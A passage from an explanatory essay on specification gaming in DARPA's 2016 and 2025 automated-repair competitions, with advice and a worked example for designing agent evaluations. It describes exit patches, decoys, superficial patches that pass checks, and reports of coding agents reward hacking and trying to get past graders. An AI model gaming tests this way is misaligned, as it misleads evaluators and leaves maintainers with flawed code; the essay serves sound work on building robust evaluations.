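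Removing the padding is harder to classify because the organisers wanted to favour targeted patches but also to be fair to teams that used other methods. Deleting the PDF made room for generic defences, which conflicted only with the first aim. Team Shellphish speculated that the organisers had left most programs unoptimised to give teams room for this kind of improvement. A team that believed this could reasonably think it was doing what the organisers wanted.

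### Decoys and the idle system

Unlike an exit patch, a decoy misleads a rival rather than the scorer. If a rival wasted its attack on a decoy, the scorer correctly recorded that the attack had failed. Mechanical Phish's patches also contained decoys: a fake leak of the secret page, and a fake back door that seemed easy to exploit but wasn't. These could protect a service for a while without repairing it.

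The difference isn't absolute, because the organisers used failed attacks as a sign that a program was secure, and decoys made that sign less reliable. But fooling an opponent is a normal part of a contest between teams. It is also unclear whether the best-known decoy raised its owner's score, given the bug that came with it.

The final contained a loophole, but nobody deliberately used it. The idle system that would have finished third existed only in calculations made after the event, and Mayhem stopped working because of a fault. There is also no good reason to think the fault helped Mayhem. Team Shellphish thought that Mayhem "might have absolutely dominated the competition" if it had kept running. It would have been specification gaming if a team had foreseen how few attacks would succeed and deliberately entered an idle machine.

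### Wrong patches without a trick

The semantically wrong patches are the only cases in the table where a learned system wrote the code. They passed automatic checks without meeting DARPA's definition of a patch, so they fit Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming. That does not establish that the models were exploiting the checks, and some of the evidence suggests they simply failed to write correct patches.

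In Mongoose, a networking library, instructions in the source code caused the crash reports to list the wrong files. Zhang and colleagues found that the agents repaired the files listed in the reports and missed the combined file that also needed fixing. An honest human programmer could easily have made the same mistake.

The fixed limits on endless loops look more suspicious, since they remove the symptom without correcting the loop. But there is an innocent explanation for these too. An agent may add a limit because it can't find the cause and has no better idea. Patching systems rely heavily on the trace a crash leaves, which shows where in the code it happened, and a timeout gives them much less information. Of the seven Java flaws that neither the finalists nor the two laboratory agents managed to patch, four were endless loops.

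The finalists' engineers did not ask their systems for superficial patches either. Shellphish's system used a language model to assess whether each patch was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. Fuzzing Brain did the same for patches it wrote without a PoV.

Selection can also produce wrong patches, even when no part of the system prefers them. In the laboratory tests, each agent could write up to three patches per run, with three runs for each flaw. Team Atlanta's system in the final tried several agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks. Suppose a system faces equal numbers of easy and hard flaws, with these chances on each independent attempt:

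| | Correct patch | Wrong patch that passes | No passing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaw | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Hard flaw | 1% | 10% | 89% |

In this invented example, about 25% of the passing patches are wrong when the system makes one attempt per flaw. If it makes up to nine attempts and keeps the first patch that passes, about 44% are wrong. The system has almost always solved the easy flaws after a few attempts, so later attempts mostly turn failures on hard flaws into wrong patches that pass. The effect requires only that some flaws are much harder to fix than to hide.

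It is also uncertain how many wrong patches earned points in the competition. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a system that coordinates several patching agents, reports that the organisers checked submitted patches by hand after the event, and concludes that systems had to produce patches that were actually correct. If the reviewers caught every wrong patch, none of those patches raised a score, and the specification with manual review was better than its automated checks alone. However, DARPA's scoring guide provided for reviews of "quality and integrity" without specifying how a subtle error would affect the score.

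### Goodhart's law and the case for the label

The organisers' account is good evidence that at least some of these cases count as specification gaming. Price and colleagues describe the lower resource use of many patched programs as an "unintended effect" of the scoring and the small programs. They also warn that decisions about scoring and measurement can lead competitors to adopt poor strategies.

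The problem also recurred in different forms. In 2015 a program could pass the crash test by exiting, in 2016 a patch could guard the one page that counted as secret, and in 2025 a patch could stop every known PoV without fixing the underlying mistake. Between these events the organisers changed the format, the software and the scoring, and language models replaced most of the hand-written repair methods. Weak opponents or tiny programs can explain some of the 2016 results, but they can't explain why an automatic check accepted a bad repair of a large open-source program in 2025.

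Goodhart's law offers a general explanation. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy. It is usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, the absence of a crash is a reasonable sign that programmers have repaired a program if they were only trying to fix it. It becomes much less reliable if they know it earns points, because they can then prevent the crash without fixing the flaw that caused it.

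Price and colleagues based much of their design on the saying "you get what you measure", which is more optimistic than Goodhart's law. Both imply that people respond to measurements, but under Goodhart's law the response can make a measurement a poor guide to what it was meant to represent. In 2016, low resource use stopped being a sign of a targeted patch once teams could offset the overhead of generic defences by deleting the padding.

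But the law doesn't explain every case. The security score in the 2016 final would have been a poor measure even if nobody had tried to exploit it, because most flawed services were never successfully attacked. Anyone could have worked out beforehand that the formula always gave an unattacked idle service the same score as a perfectly defended one whose team made no attacks. The idle system's exact placing was harder to foresee. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog about Team Shellphish's account called its third place a coincidence of the scores that teams happened to achieve, and argued that people shouldn't judge DARPA or the contest by it.

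The recurrence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every automatic test leaves something out, and someone who looks for a gap between the test and its purpose will find one. Showing that gaming was common would require knowing how many points each trick earned, and nobody has published this for most of the tricks. Price and colleagues concluded that their scoring had largely worked, since it led teams to build systems that could find and patch flaws in unfamiliar programs.

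### Objections to the label

Probably the most important objection is that people wrote the strategies in 2016, so an exit patch shows that some engineers understood the scoring, not that a machine discovered anything. Krakovna and colleagues' definition can still apply if the team and its machine count as one competitor, because that competitor scores the same points and misses the purpose of the contest in the same way whoever had the idea. But on this reading the term also covers a taxpayer who uses a legal loophole, so it is no longer specific to AI.

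Under narrower definitions, it matters who chose the behaviour. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, defines reward hacking as an agent optimising a reward signal "at the expense of the designer's intent". The engineers behind the exit patches may have done this, but their machine only followed instructions. DARPA's rule against gaming the scoring algorithm likewise applied when a team "sought to exploit" the algorithm without addressing flaws. A team whose language model produced a superficial patch by mistake would not have broken that rule, although the patch might have broken another.

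A second objection is that outwitting others is the whole point of a hacking contest. This is persuasive for decoys, which fooled opponents, but less so for exit patches, which exploited the organisers' test. The fact that the rules allowed a tactic isn't enough to show that it served their purpose, because specification gaming by definition stays within the letter of the rules.

The objection to counting wrong patches as specification gaming is that failing at a task differs from cheating at it. The difference may not matter to a maintainer who installs the patch, because the software is flawed either way, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to prevent the next bad patch. Better crash reports might have helped the agents that repaired the wrong Mongoose files, but they would do little to stop an agent that understood the flaw and chose to hide it.

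### From hand-built systems to learned ones

The 2016 competition provides good evidence about incentives, because the scoring formula determined what each strategy would earn, whether an engineer or a learning program chose it. It also showed how skilled people responded to those incentives when large prizes were at stake, sometimes in ways the organisers had not intended. Team Shellphish had planned to write targeted patches, the kind of repair the organisers most wanted. It never finished this part of its system, partly because it had too few people and partly because it feared the penalty for replacing the same program too many times.

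We can learn very little from the same evidence about what learned systems tend to do. Mechanical Phish contained a program that searched by trial and error for inputs that crashed other programs, not for ways to earn points. The contest's scoring affected Mechanical Phish's behaviour mainly through rules that people had written, such as the threshold for withdrawing a slow patch. The robot arm in the Lego experiment, by contrast, learned directly from the reward.

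So the engineers' choices, whether to use a trick or to hold back, don't show what a learned system would have done. No team entered an idle machine, although one might have won $750,000. The teams had spent months or years on their systems and wanted to see them work. A program trained on thousands of simulated finals, with only the score as its reward, would not have had that reason to avoid sitting idle.

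The AI Cyber Challenge did use learned systems, but companies had trained most of the models for general use. Zhang and colleagues identify only one finalist that trained a model further for patching, and it used that model to find relevant code. If a model tended to hide symptoms, that tendency could have come from its original training or from feedback during the task. Five of the systems prompted their models to reflect on failed patches before trying again, which could help a model make a real repair or simply pass the check.

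The competition's records make it hard to tell these explanations apart. DARPA required teams to record how their systems used language models, including inputs and outputs. But Zhang and colleagues found that teams uploaded data selectively, and that the organisers had designed the recording mainly for live monitoring and scoring, not for working out why a system behaved as it did. They also warn that they couldn't tell whether a low score reflected a lack of ability, a breakdown or a choice of strategy. A high score was somewhat more informative, because a system had to be effective in some way to earn it.

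Experiments that test directly for cheating give better evidence about learned systems. *EvilGenie* reports explicit reward hacking by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both of them and by Google's Gemini CLI. Nobody had programmed these agents to exploit the tests, whereas engineers had programmed the exit patches.

The newsletter EHO Musings discusses an OpenAI evaluation in which agents tried to get past a check that they wrongly assumed the grader would make, so their efforts did not improve their scores. This may not be specification gaming by the strict definition, since the real scoring had no gap for the agents to exploit. The attempt is still stronger evidence about the agents than the exit patches are about the machines of 2015, because the agents came up with the plan themselves. The newsletter also points out that the agents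 faced impossible tasks and earned nothing for admitting failure, so they may behave differently when an honest solution is available.

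## What the competitions teach about designing evaluations of agents

Price et al. and Zhang et al. both end with advice for future organisers, and most of it applies to any automatic test of an AI agent. People who build benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to compare agents, have learned similar lessons from their own mistakes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin et al. (2025) studied 17 popular benchmarks and wrote a checklist based on two requirements. The first, task validity, is that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The second, outcome validity, is that the grader should report success if and only if the agent has succeeded.

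An idle system could have come third in 2016, which was a failure of task validity. The wrong patches that passed every check in 2025 showed a failure of outcome validity. Both kinds of failure are common, since Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

### Score trivial entrants first

Price and colleagues advise organisers to calculate what their formula would award a team that does nothing, one that only defends, one that only attacks, and one that plays a balanced or random strategy. This takes almost no effort, and it helped the organisers find strategies that would score well without advancing automated defence. They revised the rules several times as a result. The revisions included the 2015 requirement to stop a reference PoV and the 2016 downtime penalty.

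The exercise's usefulness depends on its assumptions about the other entrants. In Price and colleagues' two-team example for the final, an idle team ties with a perfect defender that never attacks. The tie shows that the formula doesn't reward repair unless somebody attacks, but it doesn't show how much that matters. To find out, the organisers would have needed to try several rates of attack. In the actual final, attacks succeeded in about 18% of service-rounds, so an idle system's average security score would have been about 1.82 out of 2. A perfect defence could have raised that score by only 10%, before counting any loss from downtime.

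Benchmark builders have missed even simpler cases. The airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, include requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that always returned an empty response passed 38% of these tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks.

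Zhang and colleagues go further and want the organisers to enter working baseline systems. An idle entrant shows whether the lowest scores mean anything, and a simple but competent one shows how much of the score basic methods can earn. Running a full baseline is expensive, since each finalist's budget in 2025 was $135,000 for the scored round alone. Testing components separately in a laboratory is much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues paid $341 in model fees for their two patching agents and used 8,906 processor-hours for fuzzing.

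Organisers should also invent a trivial entrant for each automatic check. None of the four imaginary teams in 2015 made its programs exit instead of crash, so the calculation could not have revealed that weakness.

### Multiply the goals or add them

Price and colleagues multiplied availability, security and attack to signal that all three mattered equally and that excelling at one would not be enough to win. But a product penalises neglect of a factor only if that factor can fall close to zero. Security could do so in 2015, but in 2016 neither security nor attack could fall below 1. A system that ignored both therefore still earned half the maximum for a service that nobody attacked, and a quarter for one that rivals broke into.

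Multiplying the parts of a score also makes higher-scoring systems lose more points to the same measurement error. If the organisers measured availability 2% too low in 2016, a service that should have earned 100 points lost 2, and one that should have earned 400 lost 8. If availability had been added to the score instead, the error would have taken the same number of points from every system.

DARPA mostly added points in 2025, which preserved some useful information. A bug stopped 42-b3yond-6ug's system from submitting most of its patches, but the team still received 70.1 points for its PoVs. Multiplying PoV points by patch points would have hidden nearly all the evidence that the system was good at finding flaws. But an entrant can do well in a sum while neglecting something important. In the Hack The Box matches, where availability was worth up to 200 points, a team could draw by doing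 nothing.

A summed score also needs justified weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers based the weights on how much developer time each kind of submission would save or waste. A patch was therefore worth more than a PoV, which shows a developer that a problem exists but leaves them to fix it.

The 2025 rule for a single patch combined the two approaches. A patch had to pass the functional tests and stop the attacks to earn any points, which the organisers then added to the rest. This works well when some requirements are essential and others are desirable. But with a strict pass mark, one faulty test can reduce a good patch's score to zero.

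### Test patches with unseen attacks

If the grader tests a patch only against an attack the agent has already seen, the patch can pass by recognising that attack. Testing against hidden attacks prevents this, but skilled people have to write them, and they have to stay secret.

Other entrants' attacks take organisers less work than writing their own and can expose flaws that nobody planted, but their value depends on the entrants' skill. In 2016 the organisers relied on them completely, and 62 of the 82 challenge sets never faced a successful attack. In 2025 they also used their own PoVs, which set a minimum standard that didn't depend on the entrants. The teams' PoVs could only make the test stricter. Zhang and colleagues add that pooling PoVs this way is a model for how such systems might work together outside a contest.

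Pooling PoVs requires the organisers to work out which ones trigger the same flaw. The five flaws in shadowsocks-libev differed only by line number, and some finalists' tools treated them as one. If the organisers made the same mistake, they would reject a good patch for one flaw because it didn't stop an attack on another.

The two accounts suggest different answers on whether systems should attack one another's patches. Zhang and colleagues list such attacks as a possible format for future competitions. The 2016 final already allowed them, but in Price and colleagues' account this led to decoys and back doors, and no system is known to have attacked a flaw that a patch had accidentally introduced. Current models are much better at reading code, so the format may be worth trying again, but the organisers would still need their own attacks in case the entrants' were weak. They could also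 run one strong attacking agent against every patch, so that all entrants faced the same opponent.

Weak tests also distort benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench, in which agents write fast code for graphics chips, overestimated the share of correct answers by 31 percentage points because its random inputs missed many errors. They recommend inputs that can reveal a mistake. Negative numbers alone, for example, can't properly test a function that should turn negative numbers into zero, because a program that always returns zero would pass. They also cite a finding that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong because incorrect patches had passed its tests.

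### Publish the rule and hide the answers

Price and colleagues' advice is to make the metrics transparent, because a measurement can steer teams only if they know what it is.

In 2025 DARPA published the full scoring formula and put its method for recognising duplicate PoVs online for the teams to review. It kept the projects, its own PoVs and possibly some functional tests secret. Teams tuned their systems to the published rule, and this often helped, for example when they looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop every known attack.

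Publishing the scoring rule exposes any loopholes in it to everyone, so the organisers have to look for them first. Keeping the rule secret is a poor substitute. Secrecy did not stop teams from deleting the PDF in 2016, and it misled Trail of Bits about its own patches in 2015.

Hidden answers may become public after the event, and later models may learn them in training, so the organisers of a repeated test have to keep writing new tasks.

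Hidden answers also have to be out of the agent's reach during the test. KernelBench left the correct results in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. The agent has no access to the final test data, and a separate agent calculates the score with a standard program rather than the first agent's code. The benchmark's developers still release their code, data and evaluation tools so that other researchers can inspect the method.

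### Make measurements repeatable

Price and colleagues wanted a round to produce the same scores if they ran it twice. They generated all the random numbers available to the programs from a known starting value, and tried to control other sources of variation, such as the order in which the computer ran its tasks. When they couldn't make a measurement steady enough, they changed the scoring to limit its effect.

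Measuring elapsed time caused the organisers the most trouble, and they advise other organisers to avoid it. They tried instead to count the processor cycles that the filtering computer used, but at first this also varied too much. The drawback of ignoring elapsed time is that users notice delays. A patch that makes a mail server wait for something may use hardly any processor time and still annoy the people using it.

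DARPA avoided the problem in 2025 by leaving performance out of the score. It did give submissions less value as the hours passed, but this doesn't really conflict with Price and colleagues' advice, because a network delay of a few milliseconds makes no difference to a six-hour deadline, though it can distort the timing of a program that runs for a fraction of a second.

AI agents add another kind of variation, since the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. This is part of what the test should measure, so organisers shouldn't try to remove it. *Automating ML for Science* reports how much its results vary between runs. Zhu and colleagues' checklist addresses the variation that organisers can control by requiring them to clear away everything left over from the previous task, freeze the environment when they release the benchmark, and avoid tests that pass or fail at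 random.

### Charge for wrong submissions

If a correct submission earns *R* points and a wrong one loses *C*, a guess is worthwhile whenever its chance of being right is greater than:

*C* / (*R* + *C*)

In 2016 a failed attack carried no penalty, so *C* was zero and every guess was worth trying. Price and colleagues even saw some tactical value in failed attacks. Zhang and colleagues take almost the opposite view of wrong submissions in 2025, treating accuracy and stability as the two factors that decided the results.

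The disagreement is partly about who has to deal with the mistake. In an attack-defence contest, a failed attack wastes a rival's time, which may be what the attacker wants. When a tool for maintainers is wrong, it wastes the time of the people it is supposed to help, so its score should fall.

The penalty for wrong guesses is hard to set. If it is too low, agents will flood the test with guesses, and if it is too high, they may hold back useful work. DARPA's final formula penalized occasional mistakes only lightly, but it depended on the share of submissions that were accurate, so the penalty for a wrong guess varied with what the system had already submitted. A fixed penalty is easier to understand and sets the same threshold for when any guess is worth submitting.

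An agent should also be able to decline to answer without losing points. If a wrong patch and an honest admission of failure both score zero, the agent loses nothing by submitting the patch. Some tests need protection against guessing even when wrong answers lose points. Zhu and colleagues recommend answers that are too complex to guess and graders that an agent can't satisfy by listing every possible answer.

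### Ban gaming in words and audit by hand

A written ban can cover tricks the organisers haven't thought of, and it lets them reject a patch that obviously isn't a repair even if it passes every test. Price and colleagues kept expert judgement out of the scoring and did not forbid any method of repair. DARPA dropped both principles in 2025, when it banned particular methods and planned human reviews of the patches.

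Zhang and colleagues' results support the change, because the automatic checks in their laboratory tests accepted many wrong patches. Checking the two agents' patches by hand took two person-weeks for 110 passes, or roughly 45 minutes of expert time per pass. That is practical for a contest with a few hundred patches, but not for a benchmark that developers run every night.

Consistency is the harder problem, because two reviewers may disagree about whether a patch is crude or dishonest, and entrants can't be sure in advance what a rule against "unrealistic" patches will cover. Organisers can reduce the uncertainty by giving examples, answering questions beforehand and publishing what their audits found. DARPA did the first two, but its announcement of the results did not describe the audits.

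Reviewers can also read an AI agent's transcript, the log of what it did. CAISI recommends this partly because it reveals ordinary faults in the tools and tasks as well as cheating. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI increasingly uses transcripts to supplement pass rates. One reason is that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering effort would let the agent solve more tasks.

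Language models can do much of this reading, but someone has to check their work. *Automating ML for Science* used an auditing agent to look for gaming in every attempt and compared its verdicts with human judgement. Zhu and colleagues want similar evidence for any model used as a judge, and warn that the agent under test may try to manipulate it.

Reviewers also need good records, and the 2025 records were incomplete. Zhang and colleagues recommend planning for later analysis from the start by recording intermediate results, the system's decisions and the state of its environment.

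CAISI expects cheating to become a bigger threat if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat, and it wants evaluators to agree on methods for detecting and preventing it. Common rules would also make results easier to compare, because one evaluator may allow an agent to search the internet on a task while another counts the same search as cheating.

### Rehearse without points

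Price and colleagues emphasise finding problems on paper before the event. Zhang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to perfect the design in advance for a project as large as the AI Cyber Challenge, which lasted two years and involved more than 100 organisations while AI was changing quickly. They recommend repeated trials. Designers can find a bad incentive through arithmetic before anyone has written any code, but they need a trial to discover that a server rejects valid submissions.

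The semifinal was one such trial. Besides the rule that teams needed their own PoV before patching, it exposed a practical problem. Every project worked differently, so teams spent a lot of effort just connecting their systems to each one. The final used a common format instead. After the semifinal, DARPA held three unscored rounds in April, May and June 2025, and returned each team's logs afterwards so that the team could improve its system.

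A rehearsal should closely resemble the real event but needs its own tasks, because reusing the real ones would reveal the answers. DARPA released its last scoring guide on 6 June, a day after the third rehearsal opened, so all three rehearsals began before the final rules were published. Even after three rehearsals, the systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the scored round.

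The equivalent for benchmarks is a pilot run. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking strange results closely. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible to solve, and if they succeed only on difficult tasks, there may be a shortcut. Supplying an automatic solution for each task helps rule out impossible tasks. In *Automating ML for Science*, the developers first had agents work directly on researchers' original code. This exposed several shortcuts, which they then closed.

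The effects of few of these remedies have been measured. DARPA changed the software, the format and the scoring together between its two competitions, so the results can't show what any one change achieved. The best figure comes from CVE-Bench, the test in which agents exploit known flaws. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to it during its development and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. This figure also combines the effects of several corrections.

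### A worked example

Suppose a small team wants to test how well agents repair software. It collects 20 programs, each with one known flaw. For each program, the agent receives the source code and one working PoV, and may submit one patch.

The team's first scoring rule gives half a point if the program passes all its functional tests and another half if the PoV no longer crashes it. The maximum is 20 points. Before testing any real agents, the team works out the scores of four trivial entrants:

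- The idle entrant submits nothing, so the original programs stay in place.
- The exiter replaces every program with one that exits immediately.
- The blocker adds a line that rejects the exact input in the PoV and changes nothing else.
- The deleter removes whichever feature contains the flaw. In 5 of the 20 programs, no functional test uses that feature.

The team compares these with a plausible real agent, which repairs 10 programs correctly. For 2 more, its patches pass every test but change what the program does. For another 4, its patches stop the PoV it was given but not other attacks on the same flaw. It submits nothing for the last 4.

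Under the first rule, the blocker gets a perfect score without repairing anything, and the real agent gets 18. The idle entrant gets 10 points even though it leaves every flaw in place.

The corrected rule gives 1 point for a patch that passes all the functional tests and stops three hidden PoVs for the same flaw. A patch that fails either requirement loses half a point, and submitting nothing scores zero. Two experts then review every patch that passed, and the team counts any they reject as failures.

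| Entrant | First rule | Corrected rule, before review | Corrected rule, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exiter | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Blocker | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Deleter | 12.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| Real agent | 18 | 10 | 7 |

The hidden PoVs catch the blocker but not the deleter, because a feature that no longer exists can't be attacked. The team could catch the deleter automatically by adding functional tests that use each vulnerable feature legitimately. They would still need review to find the real agent's two subtly wrong patches. At 45 minutes each, reviewing the 12 patches that passed would take about nine hours.

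With a half-point penalty, a guess is worth submitting only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The team can publish this rule in full, along with examples of patches that reviewers would reject, as long as it keeps the grading PoVs hidden.

The team designing an evaluation also needs to check that its tests are reliable. Suppose each program has 20 functional tests, and each test has a 0.5% chance of failing even when the patch is correct. About 9.5% of correct patches would then fail at least one test, and each would lose 1.5 points, made up of the point it should have earned and the half-point penalty. If the team runs every failed test twice more and accepts the majority result, the share of correct patches that fail falls to about 0.1%.

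Twenty programs is still a small sample. An agent with an even chance of fixing each flaw would fix from 6 to 14 of them in about 96% of runs. The team would need more programs, or several runs of each agent, before it could say that an agent was better than one that scored a few points lower.
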